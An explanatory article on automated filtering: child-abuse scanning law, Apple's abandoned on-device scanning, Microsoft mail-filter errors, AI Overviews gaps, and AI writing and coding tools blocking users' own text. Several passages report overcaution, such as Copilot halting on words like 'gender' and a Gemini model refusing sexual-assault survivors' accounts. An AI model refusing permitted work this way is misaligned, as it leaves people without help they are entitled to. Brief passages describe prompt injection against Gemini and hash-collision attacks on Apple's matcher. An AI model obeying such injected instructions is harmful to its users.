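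NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, almost all from companies. It passed on more than 53,000 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. But more than 10 per cent of the industry's reports had too little information to show where the offence took place. Amazon's AI services also sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, without information that could lead police to an offender or victim. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much scanning protects children. The number of urgent cases is a better one, although NCMEC doesn't separate those that began with an automated scan.

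### What the law requires

US law requires a company that becomes aware of suspected CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC. A 2024 law extended this duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sex. Companies don't have to scan for the material proactively, according to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of companies' disclosures.

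Congress has a constitutional reason to leave scanning voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, which usually needs a warrant. If Congress forced companies to search everybody's files, a court could treat the companies as acting for the government and exclude what they found from a trial.

A company can avoid making reports by not looking for abuse images. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. Only 78 companies had access to NCMEC's list of fingerprints. Whether anybody checks a private folder for abuse images therefore depends mostly on the policy of the company that runs it.

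In the European Union, by contrast, a directive protects the confidentiality of private communications, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Companies that want to scan these messages need an exemption. The EU created a temporary one in 2021, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the member states could not agree to extend it.

Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern about the expiry in March, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The centre-right EPP, the largest group in the European Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that four out of five criminal investigations had begun with companies' reports, and that the gap was causing authorities to miss up to 55,000 reports a day.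 The second figure is hard to believe. NCMEC received about 58,000 reports a day worldwide in 2025, so the EPP's figure would mean that nearly all of them depended on the EU's exemption.

In July the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) restored the exemption until 3 April 2028. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission welcomed the return of legal certainty but called for long-term rules, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU fills legal gap on child-abuse material* (2026). The regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with every user's privacy. It calls for companies to use the least intrusive technology available, provide a way to complain and publish their error rates. The first reports of error rates should appear in early 2027.

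The exemption applies to communication services such as webmail and messaging. It applies directly to a photograph that a parent emails to a doctor, but much less clearly to the copy in the parent's cloud folder. It also excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal as examples.

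The EU is still negotiating permanent rules, which the Commission first proposed in 2022. The negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagree about what companies may search for in unencrypted content. At least nine member states want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images in specific users' accounts and require advance approval. The next round of talks is on 8 December 2026.

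Searching only for known images would have protected a father like Mark, whose photographs were not in any database, but it would also have missed the new pictures from the classroom in Google's example. Known images mostly show past abuse, while new ones are more likely to show a child who is still in danger. Scanning for new images is therefore more likely to lead to a child's rescue, but also more likely to lead to a false accusation against an innocent parent. Human review reduces the risk of false accusations but does not remove it.

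The Parliament's other condition, limiting searches to specific users, would protect far more people's privacy but would end routine scanning of everybody's mail. A company would need a reason to suspect somebody before it searched, and in Google's example of the single known image, it had no reason until it found the image. Opponents of general scanning think the added privacy is worth that loss. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against general scanning. The letter appeared just before the member states' ambassadors were due to vote on a negotiating position on 2 December.

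### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Encryption that stops a company from reading files also prevents the kind of scanning Google does. One way around this is to check files on the person's own device before they are encrypted, which engineers call client-side scanning. Apple proposed a version of it for iPhones in August 2021.

The plan covered only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's cloud storage. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photograph and compare it with a scrambled list of known abuse images stored on the phone. It would then attach an encrypted record of the comparison to the photograph. The result could not be read on the phone, and Apple could open the records only after an account had passed a threshold of about 30 matches. An Apple employee would then review the matching images, and if they were abuse images, Apple would close the account and report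 it to NCMEC.

Apple argued that this was more private than scanning on its servers, because Apple would learn nothing about the photographs of users below the threshold. It estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. The design had no classifier to judge new photographs, so it should not have flagged pictures like Mark's. The design might not have helped Russo, since NudeNet contained more than 120 images of known victims and could have passed the threshold if he had kept it in his photo library.

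The main objection was that the same system could search for anything. A government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and owners couldn't see that it had changed. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. Critics answered that a company can't always refuse to obey a law. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, cryptography and security experts compared client-side scanning, in a 2021 paper, to mass interception carried out on people's own phones and computers.

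Within two weeks of the announcement, outside researchers had copied the matching software from Apple's operating system and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. In principle, an attacker could send people harmless-looking pictures that the software would count as matches. Apple said that the final version would be different and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures. The threshold and the human review would also have made the attack difficult.

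Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) lists the abandonment as background to Europe's debate. The day it abandoned the plan, Apple also announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including photos. It later told a child-safety campaign group that scanning private data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance. Apple kept a separate feature, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images on their own devices and doesn't report anyone.

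The Internet Watch Foundation still disagrees, writing in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy. That is a reasonable description of hash matching, but it doesn't address the objection about who controls the list.

In 2023 Apple made 267 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and Google made more than 1.4 million. Most of the difference probably comes from how hard each company looks, since Apple's customers are unlikely to store such material thousands of times less often than Google's. In December 2024 a woman whose abuser had shared images of her as a small child sued Apple in California, on behalf of a group that could include thousands of victims. She argued that Apple had designed a way to find the images and then failed to use it. In February 2026 West Virginia's attorney general also sued Apple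 over abuse images in iCloud.

These lawsuits ask courts to impose a duty that Congress left out of the reporting law. They could also discourage companies from working on the problem in public, because Apple's abandoned design is part of the evidence against Apple, and a company that had never tried to build one would be harder to accuse.

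## What happens when email and search are filtered?

When Google deletes a photograph from someone's Drive, the owner usually knows it existed, but the recipient of a blocked email may not know it was sent. When Google withholds something in search, it is often an AI-written summary, and the web pages behind the summary stay available.

Email filters are meant to stop spam and *phishing* (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). They will sometimes stop a legitimate message, and then it matters whether anyone can recover it.

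### Two faults in Microsoft's email filter

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 usually get their email through Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Microsoft checks their messages with machine-learning models and with detection rules that it updates as attackers change their methods. It made serious mistakes with both within a ten-month period.

On 25 April 2025, a model in Microsoft's Exchange Online began marking legitimate mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft said the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks, according to DigitPatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. On 1 May it announced that it had solved the problem, tracked as EX1064599, by returning to the previous version of the model. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reported that the same kind of fault had affected emails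 with Adobe links from 22 to 24 April.

Microsoft said the Gmail messages went to the junk folder, where recipients could find them, but some customers had a worse problem. On Microsoft's community forum, janakkhadka (2025), in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, described Gmail messages going into *quarantine*, a holding area outside the mailbox. When somebody sent one email to two people, only one received it. The incident did not at first appear on Microsoft's status page for customers, so an administrator who looked there would have found no explanation.

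The opposite mistake followed within days. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-05 08:04)* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's notices, lists a new fault that sent suspected phishing to junk folders instead of quarantine. Microsoft did not link the two faults in these notices. The new fault was arguably more dangerous, because users can open messages in their junk folders.

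From 5 February 2026, a link-checking rule that Microsoft had updated to catch more sophisticated phishing sent legitimate messages to quarantine. Microsoft finished releasing them on 12 February, according to its closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026). *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a news summary of the company's later report, attributes the fault to a logic error that flagged thousands of harmless links. The error also stopped people from opening links in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and sent administrators false warnings that a colleague had clicked on something malicious. Other bugs in Microsoft's security systems then delayed the repair.

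Customers could do little to unblock messages themselves. In April 2025 Microsoft suggested that they create "allow" rules for Gmail senders. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that many administrators tried something similar in February 2026 and found that it had no effect. Exchange Online had labelled the messages "high confidence phishing", which overrides most of a customer's own settings, presumably because attackers often take over accounts that the customer trusts. On 10 February Microsoft disclosed that the unblocking process also had a fault. IBTimes UK raised the possibility of missed payments and lost contracts but named no business that had suffered either.

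Microsoft did not publish the number of people affected by either incident, so the error rates are unknown. The problem does recur, though. In September 2025, between the two incidents, an anti-spam service wrongly flagged links that were contained within other links, and Microsoft found more than 6,000 links affected, according to its *MO1148487*. Microsoft says it has to keep changing its criteria because spammers keep finding ways around them, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. That is a good reason to update rules often, but a weaker reason for taking a week to undo a bad update.

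Google had a different kind of failure on 24 January 2026, when Gmail's spam-checking systems became overloaded. Gmail delivered messages without the check and displayed a banner saying they had not been scanned, according to Google (2026). Those users knew they had less protection for a few hours, whereas recipients of the blocked Exchange messages often did not know anything was wrong.

### What quarantine preserves

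Microsoft keeps a quarantined message along with its subject, sender, arrival time, expiry date and the reason it was held. An administrator can read a preview with the links disabled, examine the technical record of where the message came from, and release it to the recipient. Administrators can also report a message quarantined by mistake to Microsoft, according to Microsoft's *Manage quarantined messages and files as an admin*. Exchange Online records who released or deleted each message. Because the messages quarantined in February 2026 still existed, Microsoft could deliver them complete, though late, once it had corrected the rule.

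When an assistant refuses to summarise an email thread, the emails stay in the mailbox, but an administrator has no summary to inspect, approve or release. Even if a log records the refusal, the administrator can only loosen the filter, where the supplier allows that, and tell the worker to ask again. One advantage of a refusal is that the worker usually finds out immediately.

Recipients have less control over quarantined email than administrators do. By default, ordinary users can view and release messages held as spam or ordinary phishing, but they can't see messages held as high-confidence phishing or malware, or under their own organisation's mail rules. The messages blocked in February were labelled high-confidence phishing, so by default their recipients couldn't see them in quarantine. An administrator can change the settings to show users such messages, but according to Microsoft,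 users can then only request a release, and an administrator decides whether to grant it.

Microsoft also permanently deletes held messages that nobody releases before the expiry date set by the administrator. An organisation with a full-time security team will probably find a wrongly held invoice in time, but a small firm whose only administrator also runs the accounts may not.

### The words Microsoft blocked on purpose

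In May 2025 Microsoft deliberately interfered with the email of its own employees, some of whom had been protesting against its contracts with the Israeli military. After a protest on 7 April at Microsoft's 50th anniversary event, two employees sent separate emails to thousands of colleagues. In May protesters also disrupted Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. One of them, Joe Lopez, sent another mass email, and Microsoft fired him, according to Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*.

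On 21 May employees noticed that some of their messages were not arriving. They sent each other test messages, which The Intercept, a US news site, reviewed. Emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" arrived hours late or never. Those containing "Palestinian" or a deliberate misspelling of "Palestine" seemed unaffected, and those mentioning Israel went through immediately. This is how a simple list of banned words behaves, whereas a classifier that scored a message's meaning would probably not have treated "Palestine" and "Palestinian" so differently.

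Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw confirmed the measure. He said that emailing large numbers of employees about matters unrelated to work was inappropriate, that people had sent "politically focused emails" to tens of thousands of colleagues, and that Microsoft had a separate forum for employees who wanted to discuss politics. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid called the measure censorship.

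Microsoft justified the filter by the number of recipients, but the filter acted on the words. The test messages suggest that it would have delayed even an email between two colleagues about a relative in Gaza. A limit on the number of recipients would have fitted the stated aim better, although a sender could get around it by splitting a mass email into many small ones. The statement Microsoft gave to Fortune is almost the same as Shaw's but omits "politically focused", which makes the rule sound like an ordinary limit on bulk mail instead of a rule about political content.

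Microsoft was acting here as an employer, and an employer has more right to restrict what staff send from work accounts than a supplier has to restrict its customers' email. The case is not evidence that Microsoft filters these words in other organisations' email. But employees had to work out the rule by testing, and Microsoft explained it only after they had made it public. By contrast, Microsoft published the dates and cause of its accidental faults.

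### A summary with one email missing

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can summarise messages in Gmail and use files from Docs and Drive. Before it answers, it checks this material for suspicious links and for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take control of the model). These checks are for security and don't assess whether the text is offensive, but they can still remove part of a user's own material from the answer.

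Google tells administrators that if one of several emails contains malicious instructions, Gemini leaves that email out of the summary. But it tells ordinary users that Gemini might not respond at all. So a user can't easily predict whether one bad email will lead to a refusal or to an answer based on the rest.

Suppose an office manager asks Gemini to summarise five emails from suppliers. Four suppliers confirm last year's prices. The fifth announces a 12 per cent increase from March, but its email contains a harmless link that Gemini wrongly flags as malicious. Gemini reports that suppliers have not changed their prices, and the manager sees the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons".

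The manager now knows that something is missing for security reasons. The notice doesn't identify the excluded email or its topic, so the manager has no particular reason to think it concerned prices. The notice would also be worded the same way if Gemini had excluded four of the five emails. The summary is accurate for the four emails it covers, but a budget based on it would still be wrong.

The fifth email is still in the inbox, and the manager can find it in a minute when there are only five to check. With 200 emails, finding the missing one could take as long as the reading that the summary was meant to replace. If the manager copies the summary into a report, a colleague who reads the report may never see the warning. Google advises users who think Gemini has made a mistake to send feedback, but it offers no equivalent of releasing a message from quarantine.

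Google has good reasons for leaving the email out. A model that obeyed hidden instructions could reveal personal information or take an action the user never requested. Refusing the whole request would also be safe, but leaving out one email keeps the feature working during an attack. Users lose out when the software wrongly flags their harmless messages as suspicious, as a Microsoft rule did with thousands of harmless links in February 2026.

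### Searches with no AI summary

*AI Overviews* are AI-written summaries that Google places above the ordinary results for some searches. On 30 September 2025, The Verge, a technology news site, reported that Google gave no summary for "does trump show signs of dementia" and displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search". Gülen (2025) reports in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries* that Google did provide summaries for similar searches about Joe Biden and Barack Obama.

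The Independent then ran its own searches, according to Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results*. The message no longer appeared for The Verge's question, but it did appear for "is trump in cognitive decline", while the same search about Biden produced a summary. In AI Mode, Google's chat-style version of search, the Trump question returned ten links to news reports and the Biden question returned an AI-written answer. AlterNet's *Google appears to block searches about Trump’s mental health* (2025) reported that Newsweek repeated The Verge's search on 2 October and got no summary for Trump.

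Google told The Independent that it doesn't show AI Overviews for every search. "Our systems automatically determine where an AI response will be useful," a spokesperson said, adding that the systems were not always consistent. The spokesperson said that AI Mode may show only links for some topics, such as current events. That may explain part of the difference between the Trump and Biden results, since Trump was the sitting president. But Google did not say whether it had a specific rule about Trump or about presidents.

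Lubin pointed out that YouTube, which Google owns, had agreed that week to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. The settlement gives Google a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that anyone there wrote a special rule. The reporters compared Trump only with former presidents, so their tests can't distinguish favourable treatment of Trump from caution about any serving leader.

Google searches about Trump and dementia still brought up a list of websites, as The Daily Beast's *Google Accused of Blocking Searches About Trump, 79, and Dementia* noted, although some headlines described Google as blocking searches. Users could still read about Trump's health, as they could before Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024. Removing the links would have been much more serious, because most users would have had no other sign that the articles existed.

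A missing summary may lead people to read more of the original reporting. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. For their own study, Xu and colleagues used an AI model to compare 98,020 claims from AI Overviews with the pages the summaries cited, and found that the pages did not properly support 11 per cent of the claims. Some caution about a living person's mental health is therefore reasonable. The objection is that Google did not apply the same caution to Biden.

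### Which searches get a summary

Google says it limits AI Overviews on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), an assessment of the service for children, found no mention of AI Overviews or AI Mode in Google's search content policies or its family safety guidance. To work out the criteria, outsiders have to run thousands of searches and look for patterns.

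Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) covers politicians and, separately, 863 topics trending in December 2025. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes a study of more than 17,000 results pages in Australia. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care.

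| Searches | Study | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All trending searches, US, 2026 | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Trending searches about politics | Xu and colleagues | 7.5% |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
| Topics trending for five days or less | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | 4.8% |
| Topics trending for longer | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | 12.7% |
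| Politicians | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | 93.8% |
| Politics and news, Australia, 2025 | ADM+S Centre | Nearly half |
| Pregnancy and baby care | Hu and colleagues | 84% |

Google clearly has no general ban on political summaries, since one study found them for almost every politician. Xu and colleagues interpret the low rate for trending political searches as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices, but their own figures point to other possible reasons. Climate had about the same rate as politics, and beauty and fashion had a lower one, at 3.5 per cent, though from only 142 searches. Phrasing also makes a large difference, as only 9.5 per cent of searches that were not questions produced a summary. The topic rates don't adjust for this, and many trending political searches are probably just a name or an event.

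Topics that had been trending for more than five days were also over twice as likely to get a summary as newer ones. This fits Google's remark about current events and is sensible, since early reports of a news story are often wrong.

Health is also a sensitive topic, yet Google summarises it more readily than politics. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 26.6 per cent of trending health searches, and Hu and colleagues found them on most questions about pregnancy. Only 11 per cent of the summaries on pregnancy and baby care included a medical safeguard. If Google withheld summaries mainly to avoid harm, one would expect it to be at least as careful with health.

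The Australian study is the clearest evidence that Google treats some political searches differently. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral researcher at Queensland University of Technology, found that the "not available" message appeared most often for political figures and sensitive political topics. Weinbrand collected the data between April and June 2025, before The Verge's report, so the pattern was not confined to one question about Trump. Users can't tell from the message whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer.

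For seven searches, Xu and colleagues found the "not available" notice in a hidden part of the results page's code, where a visitor would not have seen it.

Google also filters the sources that a summary may use. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) reports a test on 2 April 2026 in which researchers typed 1,000 titles of Reddit posts into Google by hand, half of them from adult posts. Google produced a summary for 57 per cent of the ordinary titles and 38 per cent of the adult ones. None of the 190 summaries for adult titles cited an adult post, so a person who typed a post's exact title got an answer drawn from other sources. The researchers think Google answered these searches because a title often reads like an innocent question without its picture or video.

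## What happens when writing and coding tools refuse the user's own text?

When editing software refuses to work on a paragraph, the writer still has the text, and when a coding assistant stops making suggestions, the programmer can still type the code. They lose the help, as a searcher does when Google withholds a summary, and often have to guess why the tool stopped.

### Apple's warnings about swearing and murder

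Apple released Writing Tools to developers in the summer of 2024, in a test version of iOS 18.1. The technology site TechCrunch tried it soon afterwards, and EMEA Tribune republished its article as *Apple Intelligence’s writing tools stumble on swears and controversial topics*. When the reporter asked the software to rewrite a sentence containing "bastard" or a stronger swear word, it displayed a warning that it was not designed for that type of content and that the quality might vary. Mentions of drugs, killing or murder triggered the same warning.

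Writing Tools still produced a rewrite when it showed a warning. In one test, the reporter replaced a swear word with "crappy", and the warning disappeared but the suggested rewrite stayed exactly the same. In that sentence, at least, the warning depended on a word in the original and not on the quality of the rewrite. The warning had some basis in other cases, where the rewrite lost the tone of the original.

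TechCrunch asked Apple which subjects would trigger the message, but Apple had given no details when Digital Watch's *AI writing tools in Apple’s iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions* summarised the test. One hint comes from Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, who quoted the instructions Apple gives a model that checks requests for AI-generated images. The model must mark a request as unsafe if it involves any of about a dozen categories, including drugs, offensive words, violence, weapons and nudity. Apple did not say that Writing Tools uses the same categories, but the subjects overlap. Such a list makes more sense for pictures, where the software creates something new at the user's request, than for tidying a sentence about a murder that a crime writer has already written.

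For years, the iPhone's keyboard would not suggest swear words. In 2023, iOS 17 finally let it learn the ones a user types. Less than a year later, Apple's new AI editor was warning users about the same words.

In other cases, such as the high-school love story, the software showed much the same message but gave no rewrite, so a user could easily mistake a warning for a refusal and give up.

Apple has now partly replaced Writing Tools. According to iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27*, Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September 2026 with a new version of its assistant, Siri AI. The assistant is still a test version with a waiting list, and it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. People who have it get Write with Siri, while others keep the older Writing Tools panel, which Apple still documents in *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*. In the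 developer-forum thread *UIWritingToolsCoordinator isWritingToolsAvailable Functionality on iOS 27*, an Apple engineer explained that the system reports Writing Tools as unavailable to apps where Siri AI is switched on. Two people with the same phone may therefore have different editing software, possibly with different filters.

The change would make it harder for Apple to filter proofreading more leniently than new writing. The old panel had separate buttons for proofreading and rewriting, so clicking either one showed that the user wanted to work on existing text. Write with Siri takes requests in ordinary language and can either write something new or proofread existing text, so the software would first have to identify which the user wants.

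Write with Siri makes changes to a text easier to check. 9to5Mac reports that it shows the document before and after a rewrite, with a button to undo the change. A novelist could see if the software had replaced a character's swearing with something milder. But in *New Apple Intelligence*, a user who works in several languages describes losing the older tool's shortcut, which proofread a text and replaced it in one step. That person now copies the text into Siri and copies the answer back.

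It is unclear whether Write with Siri still warns about swearing or murder. The nearest evidence comes from developers who tested the language model that Apple offers to their apps, and it suggests stricter behaviour in iOS 27. After the developer of the glucose and menstrual-cycle app complained in *Foundation Models* that every prompt was failing, the maker of a journaling app reported the same problem. The same journaling app worked flawlessly on iOS 26 but met constant refusals on the test version of iOS 27. Apple may have corrected this before the public release, and Write with Siri may use a different model.

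### The words that stopped GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot contained a list of 1,170 words that stopped it from responding to code or making a suggestion. GitHub had run each word through a *hash function*, which turns text into a number, and stored only the numbers, so the list was not in readable form.

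The hash function Copilot used starts from a fixed number, then takes each character of the word in turn, multiplies the running total by 33 and combines the result with the character's code. It keeps 32 bits of the total, so every word becomes one of about 4.3 billion possible values. The word "password", for example, becomes 5e69d01f. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to get a unique word, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result is on the list. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published code that lets John the Ripper, a password-guessing program, do this automatically.

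Ordinary words were easy to recover. If someone hashes a dictionary of 100,000 words, the expected number of accidental matches with the 1,170 values is about 0.03, so a dictionary word that matches is almost certainly on the list. Slang and misspelled insults are harder because the guesser has to try combinations of letters. Of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight lower-case letters, some 57,000 would match by accident. Nearly all of those would be nonsense, so a person would have to pick out the plausible ones. Dolan-Gavitt's code therefore marks its matches as inexact.

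According to NYU's *Banned*, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as slurs. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was the cause and suspected that, apart from altruism, companies feared becoming "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry".

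A company could also have a better reason to be careful with words about people. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes tests of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot. When the researchers typed the start of a function called "gender", Codex often completed it with only two genders. For a function called "race", many of the most common completions sorted people into a few categories that could not overlap. In a few tests that began with classifying people by age, Codex then suggested classifying them by emotion. The researchers wrote that developers might need to train a model not to respond to some sensitive prompts.

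This worry is reasonable, because a programmer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke and put a careless assumption about race or gender into a form that thousands of people have to fill in. But the tests concerned functions that classify people, and a word list also blocks suggestions for fields that only store what people have said about themselves. The list doesn't prevent the bad function either, because a programmer who gets no suggestion may well write a function with the same two categories.

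In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users reported that suggestions stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex", before most programmers knew the cause. One user worked in the fashion industry, where shop software can hardly avoid customers' age and gender, and called the banned words an American bias. Elsewhere, a hospital programmer described trying to reconcile how the hospital's old and new systems record sex and gender identity. Another programmer, who worked on school software, found that Copilot would suggest the field name "HomePhone" but not "Gender".

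Copilot builds its prompt from the code around the cursor, so one word can disrupt a lot of work. A gender field in a customer record, for example, can also disrupt work on the postal address and order history. Some programmers also reported trouble with names beginning "trans_", a common abbreviation for "transaction", presumably because the filter split the name at the underscore and treated "trans" as a separate word.

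Commenters suggested adding "x_" to the front of a blocked name or using code words. These workarounds are harmless in a private script, but a field name in a hospital database may appear in dozens of other programs, and later readers of the code must work out what the disguised name means. One programmer who wrote a slur detector reported having to remove the list of slurs, which the program needed to work, from the file before Copilot would help.

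Other people tried to reproduce the problem and couldn't. One asked Copilot for a script to sort contacts by gender and then to show transgender people in bold, and got both. This person probably used Copilot Chat, which answers written requests, whereas the complaints were about the suggestions that appear during typing. GitHub ran the two as separate products with separate software, and their filters evidently differed.

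### Whether Copilot still stops

Programmers were still reporting blocked suggestions in early 2025, but GitHub and Microsoft have since rebuilt the feature. According to *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the team behind Microsoft's VS Code editor was moving the suggestions into the Copilot Chat extension in November 2025 and planned to withdraw the old extension by early 2026. The old blocklist may have disappeared with that extension, or it may have survived, since the team said it had carried over "the vast majority of features".

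GitHub's current description of its filters doesn't mention a word list. According to its *Application card* for inline suggestions, the filters check suggestions for harmful or offensive content and for insecure code. GitHub tests the feature for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the same four subjects as Azure's text filter, and for other risks such as copied code. The filters sound more like a classifier than a word list. A classifier would be unlikely to flag a field called "gender", although it could still flag a file full of slurs.

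Because the team has published the code for inline suggestions, a programmer could now look for a word list there without cracking any hashes. The search would not be conclusive, because GitHub can also filter on its own servers. The quickest test would be to create a file with a gender field and see whether suggestions appear. If they did, at least that word would no longer be blocking them.

Switching to another company's model may not avoid GitHub's filter either. Organisations can connect Copilot Chat to a model from another company and pay for it themselves, but according to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the responses still pass through GitHub's systems, which may filter them. Such an organisation could have two companies' content policies to deal with.

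### Names that stopped ChatGPT, and a locked novel

At the end of November 2024, ChatGPT users found that it could not write the name David Mayer. It stopped partway through its response and showed an error message. People soon found other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had previously produced false claims that Hood had been convicted of bribery and that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it fixed the error.

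Stopping a chatbot from inventing crimes is a good aim, but blocking a name also affects everyone else who has it and every task in which it appears. A teacher could not have used ChatGPT to alphabetize a class list if a pupil was called Brian Hood. Blocking the name was presumably much easier than detecting false statements about one particular man, which requires determining who is meant and what is true.

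In June 2022 a novelist who writes as Mitu reported that WPS Office, a word processor made by the Beijing company Kingsoft, had blocked access to an unpublished draft of about a million words. The software had flagged the draft as containing prohibited content. After the complaint spread on Chinese social media, Kingsoft denied that it deleted people's files and said the case concerned an online sharing link for the document, which it had disabled as the law required.

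By Kingsoft's account, this was a restriction on publishing, whereas Mitu described a lock on the author's own manuscript. Even by Kingsoft's account, the company checked a novel that no publisher had released. Chinese law requires online services to stop the spread of prohibited information, so an author who moved to another Chinese service would face similar rules.

Apple, GitHub and OpenAI chose their own lists, and their users can switch to other products. Their filters also left the user's text in place. But here too, the writers and programmers did not know which words would trigger the filters, or that political terms could be among them. GitHub's list included "communist" and "Palestine", though no law required it.

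### An app for survivors of sexual assault

Jack Darcy, a software developer and security researcher in Brisbane, built apps that turn survivors' own written accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for the police, a lawyer or a therapist. The apps relied on Google's Gemini models. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps.

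Darcy's apps had their own filter, which users could switch off, and Darcy had also turned off Google's adjustable filters. This worked until Google released a new test version, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06, in May 2025. Darcy then complained on Google's developer forum, in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, that the model refused to process survivors' accounts or returned empty stock phrases, even with every filter off. Users reported that the software had stopped during intake interviews, while clients were telling their stories.

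According to Techzine, the update seemed to have made the filter settings unusable. But the refusals Darcy described were in the model's own words, which suggests that the new model itself was refusing. Google's filter settings don't control that, so they may have worked as designed. Google hasn't confirmed this. Either way, Darcy had followed Google's instructions for allowing such material and still got refusals.

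The developer of InnerPiece, an app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, had the same trouble as Darcy, and its users were told that their experiences were too explicit to process. Techzine's information about InnerPiece also came from Darcy, though, and nobody has published a count of the people affected.

Developers on the forum also complained about how Google introduced the model. Programs that use a model over the internet request it by a version name, which often includes a date. Developers who had tested their software with "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" expected that name to keep giving them the March model. According to the forum, Google instead began sending those requests to the May model without warning. An app could therefore start behaving differently although its developer had changed nothing, and the developer could not get the old model back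 by requesting it by name.

Google could defend the redirect on the grounds that the model was a preview. One forum member replied that the May version was for testing and feedback, not for finished products. Even a developer who condemned the redirect accepted that Google's policy on previews technically allowed it. On this view, Darcy took a risk by building a service for vulnerable people on an unfinished model.

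That is a fair criticism of Darcy, but it doesn't fully excuse Google. By Darcy's account, Google's staff had held several meetings with him and were arranging a contract worth five figures a month, so they had reason to know what the app did. A date in a model's name also suggests that the model will stay the same. Google could have retired the March address and returned an error, which would have prompted developers to choose a replacement and test it. It probably chose the redirect because an error would have stopped every app still using the old name, while the redirect kept most of them running. That was probably the better choice for ordinary chatbots, but for an app that takes statements from rape survivors, an outage that the developer could see and explain would have been less harmful than a model that accepted the beginning of a story and refused the rest.

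Google told reporters that it was aware of the complaint, according to Techzine, but did not explain what had changed or why.

A model that tidies a survivor's account can add a detail or hide an uncertainty, and a defence lawyer could use the difference between the two versions to attack the witness. A supplier also can't tell from the text whether the writer is a survivor describing a crime or someone who wants explicit material. These are serious reasons to be careful, but they don't explain the sudden change in May, because both applied equally to the March model.

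### Lawsuits, medical records and the suppliers' reasons

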